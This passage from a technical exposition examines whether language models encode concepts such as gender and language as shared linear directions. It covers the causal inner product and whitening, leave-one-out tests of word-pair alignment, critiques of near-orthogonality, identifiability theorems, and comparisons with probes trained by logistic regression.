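When $L = 1$, a context with $\lambda\cdot u = 2$ and $\lambda\cdot e = -2$ has log-odds of $1.2 - 1.6 = -0.4$. The model therefore gives "king" the higher probability, even though the direction clearly indicates "queen".

How often this happens depends on which final representations the model produces. If they were equally likely to point anywhere, the chance that the direction and the pair agree in sign would be one minus the angle between them divided by 180°:

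| Cosine of pair and direction | Residual as a share of length | Agreement in sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 56% |

Real representations do not point in random directions. In contexts about people, they may vary a lot along the gender direction and hardly at all along $e$. In that case, a pair with a low cosine can still follow the gender direction closely.

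Averaging removes much of the error in the estimated direction. If each pair has a cosine of 0.6 with the true direction and the pairs' residuals are unrelated, the average of four pairs has a cosine of 0.83 with the true direction, and the average of 11 has a cosine of 0.93. But errors common to all the pairs do not average out. If the female word in every pair is the rarer one, the direction will partly reflect rarity no matter how many pairs there are. And even a perfect direction doesn't remove the residual from "queen" minus "king", so it still predicts that pair's log-odds imperfectly.

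### Why a cosine needs a choice of inner product

All these cosines use the ordinary, or Euclidean, dot product between unembedding vectors. It is not obvious that they should. Pick any invertible matrix $A$ and any vector $b$, and replace

$$\gamma(y) \rightarrow A\gamma(y) + b, \qquad \lambda(x) \rightarrow A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the transposed inverse of $A$. The new logit of token $y$ is

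$$\big(A^{-\top}\lambda(x)\big)\cdot\big(A\gamma(y)+b\big) = \lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y) + \lambda(x)\cdot A^{-1}b$$

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and the probabilities don't change. Park and colleagues conclude that the training objective can't determine a unique set of coordinates, because it depends only on the probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) starts from the same change of coordinates to study hierarchies of concepts.

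Angles do change. Let gender have the direction (1, 0) and language the direction (0, 1) in a two-dimensional model, so that they are perpendicular, and let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gender direction stays at (1, 0), but the language direction becomes (1, 1), so the angle between them is now 45°. The final representation (2, 1) becomes (2, −1). Its dot products with the two directions are still 2 and 1, so the log-odds are the same.

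In higher dimensions, some matrix $A$ can make any eleven linearly independent difference vectors as nearly parallel as you like. This is true whether the vectors come from random word pairs or from pairs like "king" and "queen". Calling a concept's difference vectors "nearly parallel" therefore means little unless the researcher chose the inner product by a rule that doesn't use those pairs.

Exactly parallel vectors stay parallel whichever inner product you choose, and the average difference in the old coordinates becomes the average difference in the new ones. The score $\lambda\cdot\tilde\gamma_W$ doesn't change either, though it would if you scaled each difference to length one before averaging, because lengths depend on the coordinates. So you can build and use the probe without choosing an inner product, but you need one to measure how closely the pairs' differences align.

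Another check is to run the model on a few hundred contexts and count how often the score and the log-odds of a left-out word pair have the same sign. This doesn't require choosing coordinates, because both numbers are the same in all of them. The count also reflects any sign mismatches that the residual causes.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues' rule for choosing an inner product is that concepts that can vary freely of each other should be perpendicular. They define a *causal inner product* as one for which

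$$\langle\bar\gamma_W, \bar\gamma_Z\rangle_C = 0$$

for every two causally separable concepts $W$ and $Z$. An inner product has the form $\langle u, v\rangle = u^\top M v$, with a symmetric positive definite matrix $M$, so the task is to find $M$. In principle, you could estimate the directions of thousands of concepts and solve for it, but collecting that many word lists isn't feasible.

They use the vocabulary instead. Under a causal inner product, the vector $M\bar\gamma_W$ has a positive dot product with the unembedding direction of $W$ and a zero dot product with the unembedding direction of any concept separable from $W$. It should therefore work as a steering direction, which the study later tests. It also gives each token $y$ a score, $(M\bar\gamma_W)\cdot\gamma(y)$.

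Now draw a token uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Park and colleagues assume that its scores for two separable concepts are independent: learning that a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a woman. Their proof needs only the weaker condition that the scores are uncorrelated. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary, this condition reads

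$$\bar\gamma_W^\top M\,\Sigma\,M\,\bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

Setting $M = \Sigma^{-1}$ turns it into $\bar\gamma_W^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma_Z = 0$, which is the definition of a causal inner product again. This gives the estimate that the study uses:

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$$

This inner product is the ordinary dot product of the unembedding vectors after "whitening" them, which means multiplying them by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ so that they vary equally in all directions.

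The change of coordinates above doesn't affect cosines calculated with this estimate, because $\Sigma$ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$ and the matrices $A$ cancel out of the formula. The same change can alter cosines calculated with the Euclidean inner product.

But $\Sigma^{-1}$ is not the only solution. Suppose that there are $d$ mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis, and let $G$ be the matrix with these directions as columns, each scaled to length one under $M$. Park and colleagues show that

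$$M^{-1} = GG^\top \quad\text{and}\quad G^\top\Sigma^{-1}G = D$$

for some diagonal matrix $D$ with positive entries. The conditions leave $D$ open. For $d = 4{,}096$, a symmetric matrix has 8,390,656 free entries and orthogonality imposes 8,386,560 conditions, so 4,096 numbers are left over, one per concept. They set $D$ to the identity matrix and say that they have no principle for preferring it.

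The choice of $D$ sets the unit of length along each concept's axis. It doesn't affect whether the separable concepts in the basis are perpendicular, but it does change the cosine between a pair and its direction, because that cosine depends on the pair's length along one axis relative to its length along all the others. A reported cosine of 0.6 therefore depends partly on the choice of $D$, even under a causal inner product.

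The independence assumption can also fail. It concerns the vocabulary rather than running text, but concepts can be correlated there too. For example, German capitalises its nouns, so a capitalised token may be more likely to be German than a lower-case one, even though capitalisation and language can each change without the other.

As a sanity check, Park and colleagues plotted the scores of all 32,000 tokens for gender against those for English⇒French and found no correlation. The plot adds less evidence than it seems to, because with $M = \Sigma^{-1}$ the covariance of the two scores is exactly $\bar\gamma_W^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma_Z$, which they had already computed to show that the directions are perpendicular.

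### How well the pairs align in LLaMA-2

The study used the causal inner product to project the difference between each pair's word vectors onto that pair's leave-one-out direction, and did the same for 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs had substantially larger projections than the random ones. The exception was thing⇒part, which includes pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

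That failure is easy to understand, because a bus has wheels and windows as well as seats, and the names of parts have little in common. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three other models, GloVe, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. It used a different method on the models' word representations and found that part–whole and other relations that connect one word to many were hard to approximate linearly. Relations that were close to one-to-one were easier.

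Park and colleagues show these results as histograms of projections, and the whitening determines their scale. The projections of random pairs onto any direction of length one have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. A pair that projects to 10 is about seven standard deviations from zero, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But a typical difference between two whitened tokens has length $\sqrt{2 \times 4{,}096}$, or about 90, so the same pair may have a cosine of only 0.11 with the direction.

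Most of the histograms have axes marked up to 10 or 20. Even with a projection of 20, a difference of typical length would have a cosine of 0.22. Common words may have shorter whitened vectors than the average token, which would make their cosines higher, but this can't be determined from the projections alone. The projections show that the pairs share a direction to a degree that chance can't explain, but not that the pairs are close to parallel, which Definition 2.1 requires.

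### Angles between concepts, and the comparison with Gemma

Park and colleagues also computed the causal inner product between all pairs of the 27 estimated directions. Most values are near zero, as they should be for separable concepts. The larger values occur among the ten verb concepts and among the language pairs. Capitalisation also has larger inner products with English⇒French, French⇒German and German⇒Spanish but not with French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules.

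Surprisingly, the ordinary Euclidean inner product also worked fairly well on LLaMA-2: most separable concepts were close to perpendicular under it. The paper suggests that initialisation or some side effect of training may have kept the unembedding vectors spread about equally in all directions. In that case, $\Sigma$ would be close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and whitening would change little.

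The two inner products still gave different results for some concepts. The direction for frequent⇒infrequent (bad, terrible) had high Euclidean overlap with many separable concepts, and the causal inner product reduced it. The overlap of English⇒French with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish was low under the Euclidean inner product but high under the causal one. English⇒French stayed nearly perpendicular to German⇒Spanish, which shares no language with it.

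On Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product did not capture these relations, but the causal one still did. Gemma uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, and Park and colleagues think this may give the origin of the space a meaning that it lacks in LLaMA-2. Someone building a probe may therefore find Euclidean cosines between concept directions informative in one model and useless in another.

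### Reading French and Spanish contexts

To check that a direction estimated from word pairs works as a probe on actual text, Park and colleagues took 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts of random length from Wikipedia and ran them through LLaMA-2 7B. They then computed the dot product of each final representation with the French⇒Spanish direction. By Theorem 2.2, the dot product should be negative when the model gives the French word of a pair a higher probability than the Spanish one, and positive when the Spanish word is more probable. The histograms for the two languages separate on either side of zero, as expected.

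Scoring the same contexts against the male⇒female direction, as a control, gave overlapping histograms for French and Spanish and did not predict the language. The result therefore depends on which direction is used, and French and Spanish representations don't differ along every one.

The scores are small, mostly between −0.4 and 0.4, because the direction is scaled to length one under the causal inner product. If a pair projects to 10 on that direction, a score of 0.3 adds 3 to the pair's log-odds, which by itself makes the Spanish word about 20 times as likely as the French one.

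The study reports the reading test only as histograms. It doesn't give the probe's accuracy or the number of contexts on the wrong side of zero, so readers can't directly compare its performance with the percentages published for trained probes.

The contexts were also not fully random. According to the appendix, each one stops just before a word from a list of known translations, such as "musique" or "música". The theorem is most relevant at these positions because the next word is one of a French–Spanish pair. A context that ends before a comma, a number or a name would be a harder test. However, nothing was fitted to the contexts, not even the threshold, so the separation can't come from overfitting them.

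### The objection that everything is nearly perpendicular

In high dimensions, even random vectors are usually nearly perpendicular. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64 for LLaMA-2. In a table of cosines between 27 random directions, almost every entry would be near zero.

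Golechha and Nandi (2024) made this objection in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, using experiments on Gemma. They mainly criticized a later study by Park's group, which uses the same whitening to study hierarchical concepts such as mammal and animal. They ran that study's published code on word lists for emotions, where joy and sadness ought to be opposites, and on five "nonsense" categories of unrelated words. In both cases the directions were perpendicular, as they were for animals.

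Golechha and colleagues then replaced the unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones and got the same result. They also argue that whitening alone produces this result. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any made-up hierarchy of concepts would pass the test. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening makes the vectors only approximately perpendicular, but closely enough that Golechha and colleagues call the orthogonality results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" in their abstract.

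A co-author of the criticised study replied in the comments that the plot for joy and sadness was made without estimating a direction for joy. Estimating one gave a cosine of 0.22 between the joy and sadness directions. That is small, but ten times the typical size for random directions in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. It is also positive, so joy and sadness are not opposites under this inner product, and Golechha and Nandi still worry about what that means for steering a model from one to the other.

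The revised version of the hierarchy study replied by adding random baselines, but Lee and colleagues found part of this reply unconvincing. One of the new comparisons measures the angle between a random vector and the difference between that same vector and another. This angle is far from a right angle even if the concepts are unrelated.

For the LLaMA-2 results, the objection undermines the evidence from near-zero cosines but not the evidence from the alignment of the pairs. A cosine close to zero between gender and language is very little evidence, because random directions would produce one too. In the leave-one-out test, however, random unembedding vectors would give projections of each pair on the average of the others that centre on zero, provided that the pairs share no words. High dimensions strengthen this test because they make accidental alignment less likely.

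The blocks among related concepts are harder to judge. Random directions wouldn't produce them, but shared words would. "Adding" minus "add" and "added" minus "add" both contain "add", so if two concepts use the same verbs, even random unembedding vectors give their directions a cosine of 0.5. Some of the verb block therefore comes from shared words. The same is true of English⇒French and French⇒German, to the extent that their lists contain the same French words. The overlap between capitalisation and language is better evidence, since a pair like "always" and "Always" is unlikely to share tokens with a list of French–German translations.

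To test how much of the overlap reflects meaning, one could randomly reassign the unembedding vectors to tokens and recompute the whole table. This preserves the covariance and the shared words but destroys any link to meaning, so any overlap above the shuffled values is something the model learned.

### Newer models

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, repeated most of these tests on Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. They compared all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages and added three non-language concepts, including gender. The leave-one-out projections were again generally larger than the random baseline. The separation was clean for gender and partial for most language pairs. Closely related languages, such as Dutch and Swedish, showed a weaker but still non-random alignment.

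They accept that near-orthogonality can arise from whitening in high dimensions, and look instead at which directions are not perpendicular. These exceptions follow known similarities between languages, and German again overlaps with capitalisation. This is a reasonable answer, though shared words complicate it here too. In 168 of the 378 possible comparisons between the 28 contrasts, the two contrasts share a language and would probably overlap anyway, so the other 210 are the informative ones.

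In their reading test, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French from Spanish contexts, even though neither language was in its word pairs. A direction built from clean pairs can therefore still respond to a concept it was not meant to capture, and gender was an easy control by comparison. Like the original study, this one shows histograms rather than accuracies, and all eight languages use the Latin alphabet.

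Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether whitening with a model's own covariance matrix helps transfer concept vectors from one language to another. They used Park and colleagues' 27 concepts on 17 models from families including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. They whitened the vectors and then rotated them, using either the real covariance matrix or a control with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. Whitening with the real matrix beat rotation alone in 50.3% of cases and whitening with the control did so in 51.0%, so the real matrix gave no advantage over the control.

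This weakens the claim that the covariance reveals a special geometry of concepts, but it isn't a direct test of the causal inner product. The concept vectors came from the models' internal representations of words rather than from the output layer. Acharya and colleagues also computed the matrix separately for each language and didn't subtract the mean, so their matrix, unlike $\Sigma$, changes if you add the same vector to every unembedding vector.

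In four of the models, they compared each concept's average difference between unembedding vectors with the differences for 1,000 random token pairs. The concept directions lay more along the axes on which the vocabulary varies most than the random differences did ($p < 10^{-4}$ in every model). Random vectors would not show such a gap. Part of it may arise because the concept pairs are familiar words while many of the random tokens are fragments, so a baseline of equally common words would be more convincing. The finding also matters for the choice of inner product because whitening shrinks these high-variance axes, so the causal inner product gives less weight to the part of the space where the word-pair directions are concentrated.

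## Why training may give word pairs a shared direction

The softmax makes the log-odds of every pair of tokens linear in the final representation, but it doesn't make the unembedding difference "queen" minus "king" parallel to "woman" minus "man". Random unembedding vectors show no such alignment, so the alignment Park and colleagues measured in LLaMA-2 must come from training.

If the differences between paired words are parallel, the log-odds of different pairs are proportional in every context. Perhaps English text approximately has this regularity and a well-trained model reproduces it. The regularity can't be exact, because in a report on a chess game, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" depend on the position on the board, while those of "woman" against "man" do not. A model that predicted English perfectly would therefore have differences that aren't quite parallel. Theories of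 the alignment either assume a simplified language without such cases or attribute the alignment to the training procedure.

### A model of concepts and next words

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* starts from a simple model of text in which the values of binary concepts, such as gender and royalty, determine the next word, and each combination of values has its own word. The context fixes the values of some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The probabilities of the next word depend only on the values the context has fixed.

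Suppose that gender is independent of all other concepts and that 60% of the people in the text are women. Aligned differences then follow in four steps:

1. In any context that leaves gender open, the odds of the female word against its male partner are 60 to 40, so the log-odds are 0.405 for every pair.
2. Training minimises cross-entropy, the average of minus the log-probability that the model gives to the actual next word. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so a perfectly trained model has log-odds of 0.405 too.
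3. The log-odds are a dot product, so $\lambda(x)\cdot\delta_i = 0.405$ for every pair difference $\delta_i$ and every context $x$ that leaves gender open.
4. Subtracting this equation for two pairs gives $\lambda(x)\cdot(\delta_1-\delta_2) = 0$. Whatever distinguishes the two differences is perpendicular to all these final representations.

Within the subspace that these representations span, the differences are therefore not just parallel but equal.

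This covers exactly the contexts in which a gender probe has nothing to detect, because the log-odds are 0.405 in all of them. If men and women were equally common, the log-odds would be zero and both differences would vanish within the subspace. The argument also requires the right log-odds for words that the context rules out, such as "woman" against "man" after "The ruler of a kingdom is a". Both words have probability zero there in the model of text, so a language model can't learn their ratio from the data.

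Independence is also a strong assumption. Without it, an appendix to the paper shows only that the differences for a concept lie in a low-dimensional subspace, which need not be a single line. The paper calls the requirement that log-odds match under every possible condition "stringent".

### What gradient descent adds

A probe has something to detect when the context determines the concept. In the paper's model, a context that determines the gender to be female gives every male word a probability of zero. The true log-odds are then infinite, which no finite vectors can produce, so training keeps pushing the vectors further apart indefinitely. The paper's main result is about the direction in which training pushes them.

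Let $\lambda_F$ be the final representation of a context that settles only that the next word is female, and $\lambda_M$ that of one that settles only that it is male. For a pair with difference $\delta$, the paper uses the simplified loss

$$\exp(-\lambda_F\cdot\delta) + \exp(\lambda_M\cdot\delta)$$

The loss falls as the female word becomes more likely in the first context and the male word in the second. Now hold the two context representations fixed at $\lambda_F = (1, 1)$ and $\lambda_M = (-1, 1)$, and start two pairs in opposite directions. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, changes them as follows:

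| Stage | "queen" minus "king" | "woman" minus "man" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Later | (1, 0.42) | (1, −0.42) | 0.70 |
| Later still | (3, 0.06) | (3, −0.06) | 0.999 |

Increasing the first coordinate lowers the loss in both contexts, so it keeps growing. Increasing the second lowers the loss in one context but raises it in the other, so it shrinks towards zero. Fitting $\delta$ is the same problem as training a linear classifier to tell the two contexts apart. An earlier theorem about losses of this kind shows that gradient descent turns the weights towards the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the two contexts. That direction depends on the contexts and not on the initial weights. The difference for each gender pair has to separate the same two contexts, so all the differences end up pointing the same way.

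A second theorem covers the case where the context representations also change during training. If all the vectors start out perpendicular and equal in length, then $\lambda_F - \lambda_M$ also aligns with the pair differences. Texts that differ only in gender would then differ along the same direction as the words.

This explains alignment without assuming matched log-odds, but only for a small part of the training problem. The theorems cover contexts that settle a single concept, and the paper argues that these cases should dominate because probabilities near zero require the largest dot products. But real contexts seldom rule a word out completely; "She curtsied to the" can continue with "king". Convergence is also slow. With very small steps, the toy example takes about 12 times as long to get from the second row to the third as from the first to the second.

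Two concepts' directions can also become coupled if the training contexts cover too few combinations of settled and open concepts. For example, if the concepts are language and gender, all the French pairs might share one gender direction and the English pairs another.

### Simulations and a test on LLaMA-2

The paper tests whether ordinary training produces the alignment by simulating text with three to seven concepts. Random graphs determine which concepts influence which others, so the concepts are generally not independent, and the probabilities are drawn from between 0.3 and 0.7. The model sees part of a list of concept values and learns to predict the complete list. Each context and each word has its own freely trained vector, with as many coordinates as there are concepts.

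The average cosine ranged from 0.972 to 0.997 between the word differences for a concept, and from 0.973 to 0.990 between word differences and the corresponding context differences. These values are far above those expected for random vectors with seven coordinates. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, instead of gradient descent gave a similar pattern. The vectors also stayed aligned when the researchers left out some contexts or words.

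These simulations show that neither independence nor a transformer is necessary for the alignment. They still rely on the assumption that every combination of concepts has exactly one word, which is false for English. The simulated contexts also determine concepts with complete certainty, and the gradient-descent argument depends on that.

The paper also tests the theory on LLaMA-2 7B. For each of four language pairs, it takes 150 random samples of translated sentences from a collection of books, keeps texts of 20 to 150 tokens, and averages the difference between the final representations of the two languages. It then compares each average with the 27 unembedding directions from Park and colleagues' word lists. Matching concepts had higher cosines than unrelated ones, as the theory predicts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. The comparison used absolute values, so a context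 difference pointing from Spanish to French would have matched the French⇒Spanish word direction just as well, even though a reversed sign would make a probe get every answer wrong.

The theory may also explain why ordinary Euclidean angles were informative in LLaMA-2. If language carries no information about gender, then making a context's language clear doesn't change the gender log-odds, so the resulting change in $\lambda(x)$ must have a dot product of zero with the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king". If words and contexts also differ along the same directions, the language direction of the words is perpendicular to the gender direction. But perpendicular directions don't show that two concepts are independent, because in the simulations even dependent concepts had nearly perpendicular directions when there were enough coordinates.

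### Models with identical probabilities

Could two models make exactly the same predictions while only one of them has parallel differences? Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, prove that under suitable conditions this can't happen. The main one is a *diversity condition* with two parts:

- The final representations of all possible contexts span the whole space.
- The differences $\gamma(y)-\gamma(y_0)$ between every token and one fixed reference token span it too.

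Suppose that two models have the same number of coordinates, assign the same probability to every next token in every context, and that one of them satisfies the diversity condition. An invertible matrix $M$ then connects them:

$$\lambda(x) = M\tilde\lambda(x), \qquad \gamma(y)-\gamma(y_0) = M^{-\top}\big(\tilde\gamma(y)-\tilde\gamma(y_0)\big)$$

where the tilde marks the second model. Such a change of coordinates never alters the softmax probabilities, and the theorem adds the converse: nothing else leaves them all unchanged. Since an invertible matrix keeps parallel vectors parallel, either both models have a shared direction for gender or neither does. Parallelism is then a property of the probabilities, and the internal workings that produced them make no difference.

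Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved this version in 2021. Marconato and colleagues extend it to models that fail the diversity condition or have different numbers of coordinates. Such models can differ more, because some components of their vectors never affect a prediction. If a model's final representations have three coordinates and the third is always zero, "woman" minus "man" could be (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 5) without changing any log-odds. If "queen" minus "king" is (1, 0, 0), the cosine between the two differences is 1 in the first case and about 0.2 in the second. The differences must be parallel only in the part of the space that affects the probabilities. A low cosine between them can therefore be harmless, which is another reason to check a direction against actual log-odds.

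Marconato and colleagues prove a similar result for linear probes that predict a model's answer to a question about a text. Suppose the question "Is the text written in English?" follows the text. In some models, the part of the final representation after the question that determines the answer might be a linear function, plus a constant, of the final representation before the question. A linear probe on the earlier representation would then give exactly the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no". Under the diversity condition, either all models with the same probabilities and number of coordinates have this linear relationship or none do.

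The theorem leaves open whether a linear property holds in all equivalent models or in none, and Marconato and colleagues leave why such properties emerge, "if they do at all", to future work. Their definitions also apply to strings of random characters, whose vector differences could also be parallel. They point out that published plots of word vectors often show parallel lines in the full space, which is more than the theorem guarantees when diversity fails. Either diversity holds in those models, or the training algorithm or architecture favours particular solutions.

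### Models with nearly identical probabilities

No two separately trained models assign exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem's practical value depends on what happens when the probabilities are close. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities. A model's cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value by this same amount, so training reduces the divergence directly.

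A small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee that their representations are linearly related. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs two models that show this. In the first, each context representation is closest in direction to one token's unembedding vector. The second assigns the same unembedding vectors to different tokens and moves each context representation so that it is still closest in direction to the same token's vector. Lengthening all the unembedding vectors makes both models almost certain of the same token in each context, although no linear map connects their representations. As the vectors grew from length 3 to length 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of how linearly related the two sets of context representations are, with a maximum of 1, stayed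 at or below 0.001.

The same problem affects word pairs directly. Suppose that after "Preheat the oven to 200" the true probability of "queen" is one in a billion and a model gives it one in ten billion. This error adds at most a few billionths to the KL divergence but changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 2.3. Parallel differences require the two pairs' log-odds to be proportional in every context, but the loss penalizes errors in log-odds mainly where one of the words is plausible.

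Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers trained on the same photographs. Both arranged the classes in clusters on a plane, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost identical, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. The models therefore performed about equally well without assigning nearly equal probabilities.

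They also define a stricter distance, based on how much the difference between the models' rescaled log-probabilities varies across inputs and across tokens. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, their measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of coordinates. Because the measure never exceeds 1, the bound is informative for a model with 4,096 coordinates only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00012. The image classifiers were too far apart for the bound to apply, even with two coordinates. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations, so larger models' representations may well be more similar than the theory can guarantee.

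### Representations as log-probabilities of concepts

In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) try to derive what the final representation contains. In their model, as in the simpler model of text, discrete concepts generate both the context and the next word. But several combinations of concepts can produce the same text, so even the complete text may not reveal which concepts generated it. They claim that the final representation is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the context.

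The argument starts from Bayes' rule. Write $c$ for one combination of values of all the concepts. If the context affects the next word only through the concepts, then for every $c$

$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{P(y\mid c)\,P(c\mid x)}{P(c\mid x,y)}$$

Take logarithms, average over all $c$ with weights $P(c\mid y)$, and subtract the same equation for a reference token $y_0$. For a perfectly trained model, the left-hand side becomes the familiar dot product:

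$$\lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(y)-\gamma(y_0)\big) = \sum_c \big[P(c\mid y)-P(c\mid y_0)\big]\log P(c\mid x) + k_y - e_y(x)$$

Here $k_y$ doesn't depend on the context, and $e_y(x)$ contains the terms with $P(c\mid x,y)$. So the log-odds of two words are a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of the concept combinations. A combination gets a large weight if one word indicates it much more strongly than the other does.

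Each token gives one such equation. A model with 4,096 coordinates needs 4,096 tokens whose differences from $y_0$ are linearly independent, which is again a diversity condition. Solving the equations for $\lambda(x)$ gives

$$\lambda(x) \approx A\,\big[\log P(c\mid x)\big]_c + b$$

with a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ that are the same for all contexts, provided that the error terms are small.

To see why this would make linear probes work, suppose that the concepts are binary and independent of each other given the context. Then $\log P(c\mid x)$ is a sum with one term per concept. The weights in the earlier equation add up to zero over all combinations, so the formula simplifies to

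$$\lambda(x) \approx \sum_k a_k\,\log\frac{P(c_k=1\mid x)}{P(c_k=0\mid x)} + b$$

where $c_k$ is the value of concept $k$ and $a_k$ is a fixed vector. Each concept contributes its own log-odds along its own direction. If $a_k$ isn't a combination of the other directions, there is a weight vector that has a dot product of 1 with $a_k$ and zero with all the others, and a probe with these weights measures concept $k$ alone. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for pairs of contexts that differ in a single concept. Their concepts describe the text and not just a choice between two next words, so the result is closer to what people usually want from a probe.

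To make the error terms small, Liu and colleagues assume that the context and the next word together almost determine the concepts. They also assume that replacing one of the tokens used in the derivation with another hardly changes what one would infer about the concepts. Together, these assumptions imply that the context alone almost determines the concepts. "King" and "queen" can't both be among the tokens used in the derivation, since they imply opposite genders. The theory therefore fits a concept like "this text is in French" better than it fits gender in "The ruler of a kingdom is a", where the context leaves gender open.

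In their simulations, linear classification became more accurate as they added observed variables, since having more of these makes the concepts easier to infer. For language models, they used the same 27 concepts as Park and colleagues. For each concept, they computed the average difference between the representations of the words in each pair and trained a linear classifier on those representations. In LLaMA-2, Pythia and other models, each classifier's direction aligned much more closely with its own concept's average difference than with those of other concepts.

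This is weak evidence for the theory because random vectors would give nearly the same result. A classifier fitted to two balanced groups of nearly perpendicular vectors has roughly the same direction as the difference between the group averages, whatever the vectors represent. A better test would be to fit the classifier to other texts and use it to predict the word differences.

### Frequent and rare pairs

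None of these theories explains why some relations are linear in a model and others aren't, even when the model answers correctly for both. Hernandez and colleagues (2024) found that a linear map works well for country and capital but not for company and CEO. Lee and colleagues describe a follow-up by Merullo and colleagues (2025) on the open models GPT-J and OLMo 7B that links this difference to training data. Merullo and colleagues looked for a matrix and an offset that turn the representation of a subject, such as a country, at an earlier layer into the final-layer representation of the object, here the capital. Such maps tended to exist only when subject and object often occurred together in the training data.

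This is a broader kind of linearity than a shared direction. A matrix can rotate and stretch each country's representation, whereas an unembedding direction adds nearly the same vector to every word. Frequency may also be a proxy for other factors, since rare names are more likely to consist of several tokens. Lee and colleagues leave open whether frequency causes the linearity and whether it is the only factor.

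The finding would fit the gradient-descent account, in which the differences align gradually and rare pairs get fewer useful updates. It also suggests testing rare word pairs separately when building a probe, because lists of single-token words consist mostly of common words and may make a direction look more universal than it is.

### Which assumptions researchers have tested

In real language models, researchers have mostly tested the theories' predictions, such as the match between French–Spanish texts and French–Spanish word pairs in LLaMA-2. A successful prediction doesn't confirm the assumptions behind it, because several theories predict the same match.

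Some of the assumptions are easy to check. The assumption that each combination of concepts has only one word is wrong, since "buy" and "purchase" mean the same thing. The diversity assumption is much more plausible. Nielsen and colleagues note that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and only on the order of a thousand coordinates, so the differences between its token vectors can easily span the space. However, vectors can span a space even if they hardly vary along some directions, so computing how much they vary along each direction would be more informative than checking whether they span it.

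We can also test whether log-odds are proportional by running a model on many contexts and plotting the log-odds of "woman" versus "man" against those of "queen" versus "king". Testing the role of gradient descent takes more work because it requires saved copies of a model from different stages of training. If this account is right, the cosines between pair differences should rise during training, and rise earlier for frequent pairs than for rare ones. Training two otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in the frequency of certain pairs would show whether frequency is a cause of the earlier rise.

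## Comparing the direction with a probe trained on labelled texts

People more often build a probe by fitting logistic regression to the final representations of labelled texts. This probe also has one weight per coordinate, so we can compare its weights directly with the unembedding direction. The two must agree in one case.

### When the labels come from the model

Take many contexts and, in each, sample "king" or "queen" in proportion to the model's own probabilities for the two words. Label the context 1 if the sample is "queen" and 0 if it is "king". If $\delta$ is the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king", then

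$$P(\text{label}=1\mid x)=\sigma(\lambda(x)\cdot\delta)$$

This is the form that logistic regression assumes, with weights $\delta$ and offset zero, so the probe is correctly specified. As the number of contexts grows, the weights fitted without a penalty converge to $\delta$ if the contexts vary enough. If all the final representations lay on one flat surface, different weights would make identical predictions, so the fit couldn't single out $\delta$.

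Training a probe takes a lot of data because, with 4,096 weights and an offset, it can almost always separate up to 4,097 contexts perfectly, whatever their labels. A probe fitted to the 432 French and Spanish contexts from the reading test would get all of them right even if their labels were shuffled. When a probe can separate the contexts perfectly, its weights grow indefinitely during training unless a penalty limits them.

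The output layer already gives $\delta$, so the exercise is mainly useful for checking code. With the model's exact log-odds in place of the sampled labels, 4,096 linearly independent contexts are enough to solve for $\delta$. If the solution doesn't match the stored difference, the code may be reading the vector before the final normalisation, or the model may cap its logits.

Now suppose that the labels record which of the two words a human author actually wrote. Write $p(x)$ for the model's probability of "queen" within the pair and $y$ for the label. Logistic regression still converges to $\delta$ if

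$$E[p(x)-y]=0 \quad\text{and}\quad E[(p(x)-y)\,\lambda(x)]=0$$

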